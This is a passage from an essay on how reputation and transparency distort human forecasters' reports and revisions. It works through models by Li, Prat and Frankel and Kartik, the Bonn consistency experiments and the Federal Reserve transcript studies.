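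Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2% and a forecaster's private reading is 4%. If she trusts the two equally, she believes growth will be 3%. An evaluator who expects her to report that belief can infer from a report of 3% that her private reading was 4%. When the growth figure comes out, he will judge her by how close that reading was. Because she expects growth of 3%, she expects her reading to look one percentage point too high. If she reports 2.5% instead, he will infer a reading of 3%, which matches the growth she expects.

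An evaluator who recognizes this will infer a reading of 4% from a report of 2.5%. She would then have to report 2.25% for him to infer 3%, but he could anticipate that too, so no report can reliably show how strong her evidence is. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, she can credibly convey only the direction of her private information, such as "above the consensus".

Asking such a forecaster for another decimal place therefore gives the evaluator no extra information. An evaluator who needs to distinguish a 62% chance from a 75% chance has to reward accuracy, with a proper scoring rule or in some other way. Marinovic and colleagues note the irony that wanting to seem a good forecaster makes people worse at forecasting. They mention a report in *The Economist* that a sample of London garbage men had forecast the economy surprisingly well, presumably because they had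 no reputation as forecasters to protect.

### When standing firm pays

If an expert's concern for her reputation keeps her from credibly reporting much more than yes or no, the evaluator can still learn something from whether her answer changes. Li studies an expert who receives two pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question, the second better than the first, and reports yes or no after each. The expert knows whether she is able or mediocre, while the evaluator knows only how common each type is. He acts on her reports, the outcome becomes public, and he updates his estimate of how likely she is to be able. He then hires her for a second project, at a wage equal to the expected value of her information given that estimate. She cares only about this wage.

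Suppose half of all experts are able. An able expert's first signal is right 70% of the time and the second 90%. A weaker expert's first signal is right 60% of the time. (Li sets this at 50% for simplicity, but notes that the main results need only slight changes as long as able experts have the better first signal.) Suppose also that the wage is proportional to the perceived chance that the expert is able, and that the evaluator expects honest reports.

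An able expert is right both times with probability 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. If a weaker expert's second signal is 65% accurate, she is right both times with probability 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39. The evaluator should therefore give an expert who was right both times a 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.39), or 62%, chance of being able. The first four rows of the table give this chance for each possible record, and the remaining rows show what a weaker expert can expect when her signals conflict.

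| | Weaker expert's second signal is 65% accurate | Weaker expert's second signal is 61% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation if right, then right | 62% | 63% |
| Reputation if wrong, then right | 51% | 53% |
| Reputation if right, then wrong | 25% | 23% |
| Reputation if wrong, then wrong | 18% | 16% |
| Chance that her first forecast is right | 44.7% | 49.0% |
| Expected reputation if she revises | 39.4% | 38.1% |
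| Expected reputation if she stands firm | 37.4% | 39.2% |

She gains by revising if she has the better second signal, but with the worse one she gains by standing firm, even though she thinks her first forecast is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If that forecast is right, standing firm gives her a reputation of 63% instead of 23%, a gain of 40 points. If it is wrong, she ends up with 16% instead of 53%, a loss of about 36 points. Because the odds are nearly even, the larger possible gain outweighs the possible loss. She therefore has a reason to report dishonestly even though the evaluator doesn't dislike people who change their minds. The evaluator is using Bayes' rule, and under honest reporting a right first forecast is evidence of ability.

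An able expert with conflicting signals has no such temptation. She thinks there is only a 21% chance that her first signal was right, so in the second column she expects a reputation of 46% if she revises and 26% if she doesn't.

When weaker experts gain by standing firm, the evaluator should expect some of them to do so. As he does, a repeated forecast impresses him less and a successful revision impresses him more. In this example, the gain disappears once weaker experts stand firm in about 3% of their conflicts, so the damage is tiny. The damage is far worse in one of Li's examples, where only one expert in a thousand is able. The able experts' first signal is 95% accurate and their second is perfect. The others start with a coin toss and then get a signal that is 90% accurate. When their signals conflict, these mediocre experts repeat the coin toss half of the time, so their final reports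 are right 70% of the time instead of a possible 90%.

### When both types defend their first report

Able experts are honest in these examples because they learn faster. By Li's definition, one expert learns faster than another if she is more confident in her second signal when it conflicts with her first. Able experts can have better signals at both dates and still learn more slowly.

Suppose 30% of experts are able. Their first signal is right 90% of the time and their second 92%, while the other experts' signals are right 50% and then 80% of the time. When her two signals conflict, an able expert is only 56% sure of the second, while a weaker expert is 80% sure of hers. The able expert therefore has more reason to stand by her first report, which rested on a strong signal and makes her look able if it turns out to be right. Once able experts stop revising, any revision identifies a weaker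 expert, so the weaker ones stop revising too. The evaluator then learns nothing from the second report, even though everyone has received better evidence.

The same thing happens if the second signal is no better than the first. An employer who asks for a new forecast every Monday, when each week's evidence is about as good as the last, may hear the first forecast repeated.

### When a change of mind signals talent

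The evaluator may have to act long before he knows who was right. How he pays an expert partly determines whether he should trust her more or less for changing her mind.

Li points out that a good expert can be worth disproportionately more than a mediocre one. If an investor needs to be very sure before he risks his money, a mediocre expert's approval never persuades him, so it is worth nothing, while an able expert's approval may lead to a profitable investment. An expert's wage then rises slowly or not at all at low levels of perceived ability and steeply at high levels. This encourages experts to gamble, and weaker experts gamble by standing firm, because that produces either the best possible record or the worst.

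For example, suppose again that half of experts are able, with a first signal that is right 70% of the time and a second that is right 90% of the time, and that both of a weaker expert's signals are barely better than coin tosses. If pay is proportional to perceived ability, Li's formulas imply that weaker experts stick with their first answer in about 12% of cases where their signals conflict. They therefore change their minds on 44% of questions, compared with 34% for able experts, so a change of mind suggests lower ability.

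If the employer pays nothing to anyone whose final report is wrong, being wrong twice is no worse than being wrong once, so standing firm becomes less risky. Weaker experts then stand firm in 40% of their conflicts and change their minds on only 30% of questions. A change of mind becomes slightly more common among able experts than among weaker ones, so it counts in the expert's favour before anyone knows the outcome.

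This reversal requires experts to know their own ability. If they know no more about it than the evaluator does, Li finds that consistency always looks better. So it may be a mistake to admire a newcomer for changing her mind if she has had no chance to find out how good she is.

Li also warns against inferring dishonesty from the errors of people who change their minds. Studies of US Treasury bill forecasters found that those who made large revisions also made larger errors. This could happen among honest forecasters if most of them were mediocre, because mediocre forecasters would often change from a right answer to a wrong one.

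### One report or two

An employer could avoid the problem by waiting for all the evidence and asking once. The expert then has no earlier report to defend, and Li shows that the expert reports her second signal honestly. But the employer no longer learns whether the first signal agreed with the second.

How much the employer loses by this depends on what he will do with the answer. In the earlier case, weaker experts' second signals are 65% accurate, so everyone reports honestly, and a single final report is right 77.5% of the time. If the employer collects two reports as the evidence comes in, the final one is right just as often, but he can also judge how far to trust it by whether the two agree. The final report is right 86% of the time when they agree and 65% of the time when they differ.

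If the city official only wants to know which outcome is more likely, the first report adds nothing. But if he will print new timetables only when he is at least 80% sure that the tram line will open, two yeses would be enough to convince him and one never would. Li therefore recommends sequential reports when the decision needs a very precise estimate, as long as weaker experts don't distort too many of the second reports.

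A single final report is better when able experts are extremely rare, as in the example where one in a thousand is able, or when weaker experts learn faster and everyone would repeat the first report anyway.

The employer can't get both advantages by waiting until the end and then asking what the expert thought at each stage. Suppose her signals conflicted and she now trusts the second. If she reports it as her view at both dates, she will look consistent and accurate. In the example with 65% accuracy, an able expert can raise her expected reputation from 46% to 53% this way, and a weaker one from 39% to 42%. Both therefore report the second signal twice, and the first signal is lost. Asking for a probability at the end has the same flaw in Li's model, because a weaker expert can choose the number that an able expert would give.

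The employer has to collect and lock the first report before the second signal arrives, while the expert has no earlier report to be consistent with. In Li's model she reports the first signal honestly, but this depends on the two outcomes being equally likely at the start. If yes is much more likely, an able expert will see evidence for yes more often than a weaker one, who may then say yes to seem able.

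The employer also has to keep to his choice. If he wants only a final report but listens to early opinions informally, an able expert may volunteer hers to show how much she already knows, and weaker ones may feel they have to do the same. Adding more reporting dates has mixed effects. Li considers a third signal and finds that a weaker expert may be more honest about the second if she foresees having to defend the same mistake again. But if able experts' third signals are much better, weaker ones may lie more at first, since they can still change their minds later.

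### Consistency in the laboratory

Two experiments at the University of Bonn tested parts of this explanation. In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) asked people to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in a text they saw for one minute, and then to do the same for a second text. Both texts contained 233, and participants knew that the two counts were equal. All were paid for accuracy.

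A second group of 32 "principals" then chose among 64 of these people. Each principal picked one of two estimators for another counting task and earned more if that person did well. The principals saw only the gap between each person's two estimates, and the estimators knew they would earn 10 euros if chosen. Three-quarters of the principals chose the person with the smaller gap. People whose estimates were within 5 of each other had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with 22% for those whose estimates differed by more than 31.

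The estimators anticipated this. Their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a separate group of 72 people who had no principal to impress. In that group, people with smaller gaps were also more accurate, so the principals were relying on a real sign of skill. Among people who knew that a principal was watching, the link between consistency and accuracy disappeared, an example of Goodhart's law within an hour-long experiment. The published version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, also concludes that consistency is associated with skill and that people act consistently because others value it.

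The principals had little else to go on, though, and no one learned anything between the two estimates that clearly called for a change. In the second experiment, Falk and Zimmermann did give people a reason to change. They showed 54 people a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid them for an accurate estimate. Of these, 28 wrote down an estimate and showed it to the experimenter, while the other 26 only looked at the bowl. All of them then learned that an earlier group's average guess had been 2,615.

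The figure of 2,615 was good advice, since only 5 of the 28 first estimates were closer to the truth. But those who had written down an estimate used the advice less. Their final answers were on average 464 peas further from 2,615 than the other group's, and 512 further from the truth. The groups were small and individual estimates varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Participants in the pea experiment had no career reason to look good at estimating. Falk and Zimmermann suggest that participants wanted to look strong to others or to themselves, and lean towards the second explanation in *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018). There they again found that writing down a first estimate made final beliefs less accurate, and concluded that an internal desire to act consistently explained the results well. If so, locking in a first report can make a forecaster's final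 beliefs less accurate in a way that Li's model leaves out, and promising to keep the report confidential won't prevent this. The participants in the pea experiment didn't know that more information was coming. Telling forecasters in advance that they will get new evidence and a chance to revise might help, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Showing a colleague's forecast

After the first reports, the employer can also decide what to tell the forecaster before she revises. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) extends Li's setting to two experts, A and B, who each report twice. Before B makes her second report, a platform may show her A's first one. The decision maker eventually sees all four reports either way, so the platform's choice affects only what B is willing to report.

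In Lukyanov's main example, 40% of experts are able. An able expert's first signal is right 82.5% of the time and her second 95%, compared with 55% and 62.5% for a weaker expert. Suppose B is a weaker expert whose two signals conflict. If she sees nothing of A's report, she stands by her first forecast about 22% of the time. If she learns that A agreed with her, this rises to about 54%.

B can reasonably stand firm when A has agreed with her. With A's support, she should think her first forecast has a 59% chance of being right, despite her new evidence. But the decision maker already has A's report and can take it into account himself. He doesn't have B's second signal, and he doesn't learn it when she repeats her first answer.

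Lukyanov proves that in this example the best policy is to show B some of the agreements and none of the disagreements, rather than showing her every first report or withholding them all until she has revised. When A agrees with B, the platform tells her 71% of the time. Otherwise it sends nothing. B knows the policy, so when she hears nothing she infers that A probably disagreed. For a weaker B, the chance that A disagreed is then about three in four, which is just enough to make her follow her new evidence whenever it conflicts with her first forecast.

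The following figures come from Lukyanov's results and formulas for this example.

| What B sees before she revises | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 778 |
| Every first report by A | 789 |
| 71% of agreements and no disagreements | 792 |

Selective disclosure produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure. When A disagrees, the two policies have the same effect, because a weaker B with conflicting signals revises either way. They differ only in the 29% of agreements that the platform hides. In those cases, B revises when her new evidence conflicts with her first forecast, whereas under full disclosure she would often stand firm. If the platform hid more agreements, silence would discourage weaker experts less, and they would start to stand firm after it.

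The platform has to hide some agreements at random. If it always announced agreement, silence would reveal disagreement, and B would know as much as under full disclosure. With two colleagues, it can send B a confirmation only when both agree with her, without randomizing, because silence could then mean that one or both disagreed. Lukyanov shows that in examples like this one, this rule works better than telling B either nothing or everything.

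The gain of three per thousand depends on a long list of assumptions:

- Both outcomes are equally likely at the start, and the experts' signals are independent. If A and B use the same model of the economy, their agreement means much less.
- Each expert knows her own ability, and able experts learn faster.
- Experts care only about their reputations, which depend on their reports and the eventual outcome.
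- The platform keeps to its announced policy, even when it sees a disagreement that it would like to mention.
- The experts' first reports are informative. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores their evidence, and then no disclosure policy helps.

Lukyanov's proof that the policy is best covers only a range of accuracies and shares of able experts around this example. The policy still beats both alternatives if experts also receive a small reward for being right. But if they care only about being right, telling B nothing gives about 16 more correct decisions per thousand than the selective policy and 22 more than full disclosure, at the same accuracies. Without a reputation to protect, a weaker B follows her new evidence unless A's agreement gives her a good reason not to, so her report is most useful to the decision maker when she doesn't know what A said.

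The result can also change if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the experts are forecasting a flood, and failing to evacuate before a flood is nine times as bad as a false alarm. In the example, the decision maker should evacuate unless both experts say "no flood" twice. The danger is that B gets evidence of a flood and keeps it to herself because A agreed with her first "no".

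Under the selective policy, a weaker B hears about 71% of the conflicts that arise after she and A initially agree, and she stands firm in 54% of those, or about 38% of all such conflicts. If she never hears anything about A's report, she stands firm in 22%. Telling her nothing therefore leads to fewer false assurances, and the decision maker prefers it to both the selective policy and full disclosure. Lukyanov leaves open whether some other policy would be even better.

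### Choosing a schedule

An employer can ask for revisions as often as he likes if he can pay for accuracy with a proper score that matters more to the forecaster than her reputation does. He should also keep colleagues' forecasts from her until she has made her own. Lukyanov notes that Metaculus already hides the crowd's forecast at first on many questions. After she has made her forecast, the employer has reason to share the evidence behind her colleagues' forecasts, since a colleague may know something she doesn't.

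If reputation is the main reward, he should ask for a revision when much better evidence arrives, not just because a month has passed. For the tram line, that means once before the safety test and once after. He also needs to consider who can interpret the new evidence. If the test produces pages of data that only a good engineer can read, able forecasters will learn the most from it and have the least reason to defend their earlier forecasts. If it produces a plain pass or fail, weaker forecasters will catch up, and he may do better to skip the first report or get the test result himself.

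The evaluator should ask for a first report only if he would act differently on a no followed by a yes than on two yeses. If he would, he should record that report before the test and keep it fixed. If he wouldn't, a single report after the test avoids the temptation to look consistent and the stubbornness that Falk and Zimmermann found in people who had merely written a number down.

Simple policies for what to show the forecaster provide most of the benefit. In Lukyanov's example, full disclosure adds 11 correct decisions per thousand compared with no disclosure, and the lottery adds only three more. Few employers would find the lottery worth the trouble unless they handle thousands of similar questions. An employer with three forecasters could try the confirmation rule, which needs no lottery. One who mainly fears missing a disaster should show them nothing until they have all revised.

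No employer will know these accuracies to the nearest percentage point. Valsecchi's survey of such models, *Learning from Experts* (2018), points out that they also require the expert and the person she advises to agree on how evidence relates to the truth. The employer therefore has to test which schedule works. He can copy the pea experiment by giving all his forecasters the same questions and asking a random half for both an early and a final report, and the other half for only a final one. If the first group's final reports are clearly less accurate, he can decide whether the early reports are useful enough to justify the loss of accuracy.

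## Who should see the record of changed opinions

Bob's employer now has a dated file of Bob's forecasts. The employer could keep it private, show it to Bob's colleagues and clients, or publish it. Each extra reader might catch a mistake or learn something from a revision, but Bob also wants to impress each of them, which gives him another reason to leave how his beliefs really changed out of the file.

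### Seeing the bet and seeing the result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that an evaluator benefits from seeing the results of an agent's actions, but that watching the actions themselves can make the agent perform worse.

Prat's main example is abstract, but it fits a fund manager who has to bet for or against a recession next year. The chance of a recession is 50%, and half of all managers are able. An able manager always recognises a coming recession, but when none is coming, her evidence is no better than a coin toss. Other managers' evidence is never better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the manager herself, knows whether she is able.

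If her investors see only whether the bet paid off, she does best by following her evidence. She then wins five times out of eight. A win raises the investors' estimate of the chance that she is able from 50% to 60%, and a loss lowers it to 40%.

If the investors also see which way she bet, and expect her to follow her evidence, they would estimate the chance that she is able as follows.

| | Recession | No recession |
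|---|---|---|
| She bet on a recession | 67% | 50% |
| She bet against one | 0% | 50% |

Betting against a recession can never make a manager look better than betting on one, and it may ruin her. She therefore bets on a recession whatever her evidence suggests, and wins only half the time. Every other manager does the same, so the investors learn nothing about which managers are skilled.

This happens only when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able managers could also recognise a year without a recession at least 75% of the time, managers would follow their evidence again, and the investors would gain by watching the bets. The pressure to conform is also weaker if managers know how good they are, though Prat found the main results still hold.

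Investors who would do better not to look at a manager's bet may find it hard to keep a promise not to. Once the manager has bet honestly, investors always gain by finding out what the bet was. They gain most when one possible bet is much stronger evidence about ability than the other, which is also when managers would stop betting honestly if they expected anyone to look.

For a forecaster, the action is the number she reports and the result is her score. An employer could copy Prat's arrangement by having an outsider score Bob's forecasts and send back only the average. Sending back a single Brier score wouldn't hide much, because anyone who knows the outcome can work out the forecast from the score. The average might be enough for deciding whom to promote, but the city official needs the tram forecast itself to plan his timetables.

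Whoever controls the record can still choose when other people see it. In Prat's model, only the fear of being wrong stops an agent from giving the answer that sounds most impressive, and this fear is weaker if the audience may never see the result. Prat concludes that nobody should reveal a decision before its consequences are visible. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases working papers and internal recommendations only after the government has carried out the decision they relate to. The equivalent for a forecasting record is to open it when the question resolves.

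### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Reserve accidentally created something close to an experiment on publicity. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them but kept typed transcripts, which most members didn't learn about until October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

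From November 1993, members knew that the public would eventually read what they said. They had neither asked for this nor expected it, so a change in how they debated is unlikely to have caused the change in disclosure. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had argued against it to Congress, saying that members often changed their views during the discussion and that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In Tillmann's data, members' July forecast revisions became too small after the change in disclosure.

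In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage examined whether members became less willing to disagree. They studied what members said in 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, because the formal votes hide most disagreement. Members voiced less dissent from Greenspan's proposals after the change. Meade and Stasavage's 2004 working paper reported an effect on opinions about both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's leaning on its next move.

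*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found a similar decline in a longer study of 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. In those meetings, 22% of the recommendations that members voiced differed from the final decision, compared with 7% dissent in formal votes. The paper counted a member as disagreeing if he wanted an interest rate at least a quarter of a point away from the chair's. After the change, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among the governors in Washington, from 29%, and by about 4 points among the presidents of the regional banks.

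Members may simply have had less to disagree about in the calmer economy of the 1990s. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this by comparing people at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to make than veterans do, so if publicity works through reputation, it should change their behaviour more. (A former president of the St. Louis Fed once said of a young, career-minded colleague with a family to feed that "he tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".)

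The study followed the 19 members serving when the news broke, from four years before to four years after. It counted their words, questions and numbers, and used software to sort what they said into 40 topics. It also separated the two main parts of each meeting. Members prepare for weeks for the discussion of the economy. The discussion of policy is more spontaneous, and Greenspan opened it by stating his own view.

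The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear difference | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

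Newcomers brought up a wider range of topics when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing policy. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity made newcomers both prepare and conform more.

The evidence that newcomers withdrew from the conversation is fairly strong, but there is weaker evidence that they dissented less. The effect in the table is small, and it comes from a statistical estimate of dissent based on the topics members discussed. When the researchers repeated the comparison using the dissent Meade and Stasavage studied, they found no clear difference between newcomers and veterans.

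The evidence for better preparation has problems too. As a check, the researchers repeated their analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy seemed to rise by a similar amount, although this estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Numbers are also only a proxy for preparation, since a newcomer can cite more of them to look well prepared without understanding the economy any better.

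Hansen and colleagues think the committee probably gained more than it lost, because newcomers became more influential. They measured whether the topics a member raised came up later in other people's remarks, giving more weight to influence on influential members. Newcomers' influence within a meeting rose by 2% to 7% relative to veterans', depending on the measure, and their apparent influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting also rose. But if Greenspan kept to the same topics from one meeting to the next, a newcomer who copied him at the first would seem to have influenced him at the second, so some of this apparent influence may be conformity.

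Iaryczower and colleagues instead estimated how often members recommended the right policy. They found that publicity improved recommendations overall, with fewer mistakes in recessions but more in booms, mainly because members who leaned towards high or low interest rates held back their bias to look competent and impartial. Nobody can observe the right policy directly, so the model infers it from economic conditions and the recommendations themselves, and the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

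The same study suggests that people adjust what they say to suit particular audiences. Once members expected publication, the regional presidents' recommendations became more sensitive to unemployment in their own districts. In a simulation, the typical president's chance of disagreeing with the chair fell from 29% to zero as unemployment in the district rose from 3 percentage points below the national rate to just over 3 points above it.

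### Changing one's mind in front of an observer

None of the Federal Reserve studies measured how often members changed their minds during a meeting. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, could measure this in a laboratory. They divided 132 students in Zurich into groups of three, each with two committee members and an observer. The members had to decide whether a jar was blue or red. A quarter of the members learned the colour for certain, and the rest saw a single ball whose colour matched the jar's 55% of the time.

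The two members first told each other a colour, then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. Blue was the status quo, so the group chose red only if both voted for it. An observer saw either the group's decision alone, the decision and the individual votes, or everything including the chat. The observer then estimated how likely each member was to be well informed, and the members earned more when this estimate was higher.

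| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall | Rating gap between well and poorly informed members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group decision only | 28% | 26% | 27% | 16 points |
| Individual votes too | 16% | 46% | 31% | 16 points |
| Votes, messages and chat | 16% | 51% | 33% | 31 points |

The overall differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences for red jars are not. They arose because members became less willing to change their minds. When the observer saw only the group's decision, poorly informed members always deferred to a partner who claimed to know that the jar was the other colour. When the observer saw everything, they deferred only 47% of the time. The votes were then often split, which made blue the group's decision.

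Poorly informed members did have more reason to distrust their partners when the observer read the chat. In that condition, 51% of claims to be well informed were false, compared with less than 1% when the observer saw only the group's decision. Even at that rate, the partner's colour would have been right nearly three times in four, so deferring to the partner was still the better choice for the group.

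Observers rated a member who first named the wrong colour and then voted for the right one about 21 points lower than a member who was right both times. They had reason to, since members who switched in this way were in fact 28 points less likely to be well informed. Yet poorly informed members who gave way to a partner claiming to be well informed lost only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the poorly informed members who did not give way therefore stuck to an answer that was probably wrong to avoid a very small loss.

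Showing the observer only the votes was a poor compromise. Well-informed members lied to their partners about the colour 19% of the time, apparently to stand out. The groups made nearly as many mistakes as under full publicity, and the observer could distinguish good members from bad no better than under secrecy. In theory, showing the votes should have done no harm, because the members could still share everything in private and then vote together.

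Full publicity made it easier to see who was well informed, so an evaluator who is choosing staff might accept the worse decisions. An evaluator who mainly fears abandoning the status quo by mistake might even prefer those decisions. The students had nothing to prepare, so the experiment leaves out the main benefit that Hansen and colleagues found. They also had no stake in the group's decision, unlike most members of real committees.

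### Publishing every revision with reasons

An organisation could keep a public log in which forecasters record and explain each revision. The experienced forecaster who commented on the reply to Christiano recommended making such explanations a norm, as they are in the forecasting communities he knew, where people give credit for good reasoning as well as accuracy. He thought having to explain revisions would also discourage shading. Bob can justify a drop from 75% to 50% by pointing to an important new fact, but he would need an excuse for stopping at 70%.

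The reply's author agreed that explaining was part of the solution, but warned that explaining is "toxic" where people punish mistakes. Someone who explains himself exposes his reasoning, and people can blame him for any part of it. The forecaster answered that people who don't explain should get no credit. He also suggested staying in groups where people welcome thinking that is mostly correct because it helps their own thinking, and building more such groups.

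They seem to be describing different audiences, and both could be right. Refusing credit to people who don't explain their changes of opinion will persuade Bob to explain his only if he wants credit more than he fears blame. A public log therefore suits a forecasting team whose members use each other's evidence, and is riskier in an office where a rival will quote Bob's worst paragraph at his next review. Even in a friendly team, Bob can leave out reasons that don't suit him. But his colleagues can check the reasons he gives and point out what he omitted, which they can't do if he only reports a forecast of 70%.

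The log has to include every revision, because forecasters can prepare for a snapshot taken on a known date. When Prat wrote, American investment funds had to disclose their holdings every six months, and managers could rearrange them just before and after the disclosure date, a practice known as window dressing. If Bob's employer published forecasts only on the first of each month, Bob could change his forecast just before that date and change it back afterwards.

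A complete public log lets readers use the evidence at once and notice if someone later alters the record. It also protects honest forecasters' claim to credit. But if forecasters react as the Fed's newcomers did, they will prepare their entries carefully and stop asking questions or trying out half-formed ideas.

### Delay, anonymity and protection

A private log with a delayed opening keeps the same evidence, but nobody can read it until the question is resolved. Bob still has to commit himself at the time, and his readers will know the outcome when they judge him. This follows Prat's advice on timing but doesn't remove all the pressure, since the Fed's members changed their behaviour even though publication was five years away.

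A longer delay may help more. The European Central Bank planned to keep the minutes of its pre-2015 council meetings closed for 30 years. By then, few members will have careers to protect, but the minutes will be too old to help decide whom to reappoint. Neither the Fed studies nor the experiment compared different delays, so they can't show how long the delay needs to be.

Delay also stops people from using the forecasts while they are still useful. The city official could avoid this by receiving the current numbers without names and learning who gave them after the trams start running. That would work with twenty forecasters, but if there were only two, he would probably guess who gave each number.

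Anonymous trading hides even more, because a market shows a price without showing who moved it or why. According to the reply's author, a key advantage is that traders can disguise their true positions. As with Bob's sale of recession contracts, even someone who sees a trade can't be sure the trader has changed her mind. The trader answers only for her profits and losses, like the fund manager whose investors see only her results.

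Real funds offer a hint that agents can do better when evaluators see their results but not their reasoning. Prat cites a 1992 study in which American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds, although professional investors monitor pension funds much more closely. Mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns, while pension fund managers have to explain their strategies. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that having to explain strategies lowered the pension funds' returns.

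The price protects traders from blame, but it hides their reasons from everyone else. If the price of a contract on the tram line falls from 75 cents to 40, the official knows to delay printing his timetables. He doesn't know whether it fell because the trams failed a brake test, which engineers could fix in a week, or because one large trader needed cash. An employer also can't use the price to help a particular forecaster who updates too slowly.

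The remaining option is a protected channel, in which a forecaster can report a change of mind to someone who has promised not to punish her for it. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1974 when it let presidents keep some advice confidential, writing that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The tram forecaster could use such a channel to say 40% as soon as she believes it, and the official would get the number in time. The channel would not help Bob if he has talked himself into believing 70%.

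The official promises not to use these reports in deciding whom to rehire, so he needs another way to judge his forecasters. Each forecaster also has to believe his promise. The same Supreme Court ruling ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes, and the Fed published remarks its members had thought would stay private. As Prat's model suggests, an evaluator will always be tempted to look at the reports afterwards. The official can make his promise more credible by having someone with no say over hiring receive the reports, pass on the numbers without names, and delete the rest.

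## How much weight to give a measure that can be gamed

The official can still judge his forecasters by their accuracy on past questions, the quality of their explanations, or how steady they seem. The forecasters will work on whatever he rewards, sometimes at the expense of things he cares about more. He usually can't prevent this, but he can choose how much depends on each measure.

### When only part of the job has a score

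Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone when he can measure one part of the job well and another part badly or not at all. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography classes the answers.)

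Suppose a research institute can score an analyst's forecasts but can't measure how much she helps her colleagues. An extra hour of work on her forecasts is worth £100 to the institute, and an extra hour of help is worth £90. For every extra hour she spends on forecasts, she spends 0.8 hours less on helping. The extra hour therefore brings the institute only

100 − 0.8 × 90 = £28.

If the score reflects her work perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets her reward at £28 an hour, not £100. The reward should be lower still if the score is noisy and she dislikes risk. If an hour of help is worth £150, an extra hour of forecasting loses the institute £20. In theory the institute should then charge her for good forecasts, but she could avoid the charge by forecasting badly on purpose, so the best reward is probably zero. The formula can also favour a larger reward if writing up evidence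 for colleagues makes her own forecasts easier, because a reward for forecasts then encourages both kinds of work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder who divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and getting the details right, which she can't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder can shift his attention freely, any bonus for finishing on time will lead him to neglect the details entirely. The homeowner does best to pay a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is plausible for analysts who like their work but less so for those who would rather do none.

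This complicates the case for paying Bob more for accuracy. Paying him more would bring his reports closer to his beliefs, but it would also draw him away from anything the score doesn't measure, such as questions that won't resolve for ten years.

The institute could instead divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, and should reward the first strongly and the second weakly. Some analysts could then be scored on their forecasts while others gathered and shared evidence for a salary. But Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that an employer can't always separate the tasks. For example, nobody could divide Bob's job so that one person makes the forecast and another decides whether it is honest.

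### Giving a manipulable score less weight

The analyst's work on her forecasts was at least useful. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider the case where people raise their scores without doing anything useful.

Suppose the official sets each forecaster's fee according to his estimate of her skill, and he estimates her skill from how steady her forecasts are. To make the example as favourable to him as possible, suppose steadiness is a perfect guide to skill among forecasters whom nobody judges on it. Once it affects their fees, forecasters start to hide their revisions, and some do this more than others. Skill and gaming ability are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. If the official multiplies the steadiness score by a weight b to get his estimate, then

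score = skill + b × gaming ability,

because people game more when more depends on the score. His estimate is b times the score, so it differs from her true skill by

(b − 1) × skill + b² × gaming ability.

The average squared error is therefore (b − 1)² + b⁴. The first term comes from his responding too little to real differences in skill, and the second comes from gaming.

| Weight | Loss from underusing the score | Loss from gaming | Total error |
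|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Giving the score full weight is no better than ignoring it. An official who started at full weight would soon notice that half the variation in scores came from gaming. The weight that best predicts skill from those scores is 1/(1 + b²), or 0.5, so he might switch to that. Forecasters would then game less, and the best weight for their next scores would be 0.8. If he kept adjusting, he would move to 0.61, then 0.73, and eventually settle at about 0.68, which is the best weight for the scores it produces.

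He can do better with a lower weight. At 0.68 he is making the best use of the scores he has, so lowering the weight slightly would barely increase his error if the scores stayed the same. But people game less when the weight is lower, which makes the scores more informative. His total error is lowest at about 0.59, where 2b³ + b = 1.

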